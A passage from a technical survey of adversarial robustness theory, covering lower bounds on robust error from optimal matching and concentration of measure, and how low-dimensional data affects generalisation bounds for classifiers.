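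Bhagoji and colleagues solved the matching problem for 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to calculate the minimum robust error, then compared it with the robust error of adversarially trained networks. Under Euclidean attacks, the networks' error was above the minimum, and the gap grew with the attack radius, most on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

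Under ℓ∞ attacks, the calculated minimum was almost always 0. On CIFAR-10 it became positive only beyond a radius of 0.2, whereas the defences of the time worked up to 0.1. At a radius of 0.5 the attacker can turn every image the same grey, so the minimum is 1/2.

These values are exact for the 4,000 images but not for the distribution they were drawn from. On average, the minimum for a sample is below the true R*, because the best region is chosen to fit that sample. The gap can be very large in high dimensions. Suppose the pixels of a 32-by-32 colour image are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is a fair coin flip. R* is then 1/2 at every radius. But with 2,000 images per class, we would not expect any conflicting pairs until the ℓ∞ radius reached about 0.46, so the calculated minimum would be 0 up to that point. The zeros for real images therefore do not show that a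 robust classifier exists.

Positive values are more informative. Changing one of the 4,000 images changes the calculated minimum by at most 1/4,000, so a standard concentration inequality implies, with 95% confidence and no assumption about the distribution, that the true R* is at least the calculated value minus 0.02. The method can therefore prove that a given level of robust error is unavoidable, but not that it is avoidable.

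### Measuring concentration

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, noted this missing link between the sample and the distribution, and studied a different limit that does not depend on the labels. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a set of inputs with probability at least α. An attacker can cause an error from any input within ε of that set. The robust error is therefore at least h(α), the smallest probability that the ε-expansion of a set with probability α or more can have. (This counts an error when the classifier is wrong about the true label of the perturbed input, which matches the usual robust risk if true labels never change within ε.)

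For a standard Gaussian distribution and Euclidean attacks, half-spaces have the smallest expansions. With α = 0.01, h is 0.09 at ε = 1, 0.37 at ε = 2 and 0.75 at ε = 3. These values don't depend on the dimension d, but a typical input has length √d, or about 55 for d = 3,072. If images were distributed like this, every classifier with a 1% error rate would be vulnerable to relatively small changes.

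To estimate h from data, Mahloujifar and colleagues search a restricted family of sets for the one with the smallest expansion. If the sample frequencies of all sets in the family and of all their expansions are within t of the true probabilities, the estimate ĥ satisfies

h(α − t) − t ≤ ĥ(α) ≤ h(α + t) + t,

where h now refers to the best set in the family. As with RERM, the family may be simple while its expansions are not. For ℓ∞ attacks, they use the sets outside a union of boxes. They also prove that if the family grows slowly enough with the sample and can approximate any set well enough, the estimate converges to the true h.

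On most image benchmarks and radii they tested, the best robust models had much higher robust error than the estimated limit. They concluded that concentration is not the only reason image classifiers are vulnerable. The restriction to a family of sets strengthens this conclusion, because a wider search could only lower the limit. But a low limit does not imply that a robust classifier exists, since h ignores overlap between the classes.

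*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) uses half-spaces as the family. The expansion of a half-space is also a half-space, so t is of order √(d/n). For 50,000 images with d = 3,072, this is about 0.25, far above an α of 0.01, so the two-sided guarantee is vacuous. Held-out images can still give a valid upper limit on h, but not a lower one. Once the search has picked a set, m held-out images are enough to estimate the probabilities of that set and its expansion to within order 1/√m.

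### Data in a low-dimensional subspace

Many of these difficulties come from the dimension d, but data with many coordinates may vary in only a few directions. If the data lie in a flat subspace of dimension k, k replaces d in two of the guarantees.

Cullina and colleagues prove that the adversarial VC dimension of half-spaces is at most d + 1. Their proof uses the fact that the margins of all the examples are a linear function of the d + 1 numbers in (w, c). If the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace, the margins depend on only k + 1 numbers, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. RERM over half-spaces therefore has excess robust risk of order √(k/n), even if the attacker can move inputs off the subspace. For k = 10 and 50,000 images, √(k/n) is 0.014, compared with 0.25 with the full dimension d in place of k.

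The finite-sample theorem of Morris and colleagues also applies within the subspace. The learner's problem depends only on the distances between sample points, which are the same whether we describe the points by k coordinates or by d. If the class densities within the subspace satisfy the theorem's assumptions, about ε^(−3k) examples are enough. For ε = 0.1 and k = 2, that is about a million examples, whatever d is.

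Here the attacker stays on the subspace. If we label each input off the subspace by first projecting it back, a Euclidean attack gains no advantage from leaving the subspace, because projection never lengthens a perturbation in Euclidean distance. Under an ℓ∞ attack, projection onto a tilted subspace can lengthen a perturbation, so this argument fails.

The result on half-spaces requires flatness. Data on the curve (t, t², …, t^d) are one-dimensional, because the single number t describes each input. But half-spaces can label any d + 1 points on this curve in every possible way, because a linear score is a polynomial of degree d in t. Without further assumptions, the worst-case rate on this curve is still √(d/n), even for an arbitrarily weak attack.
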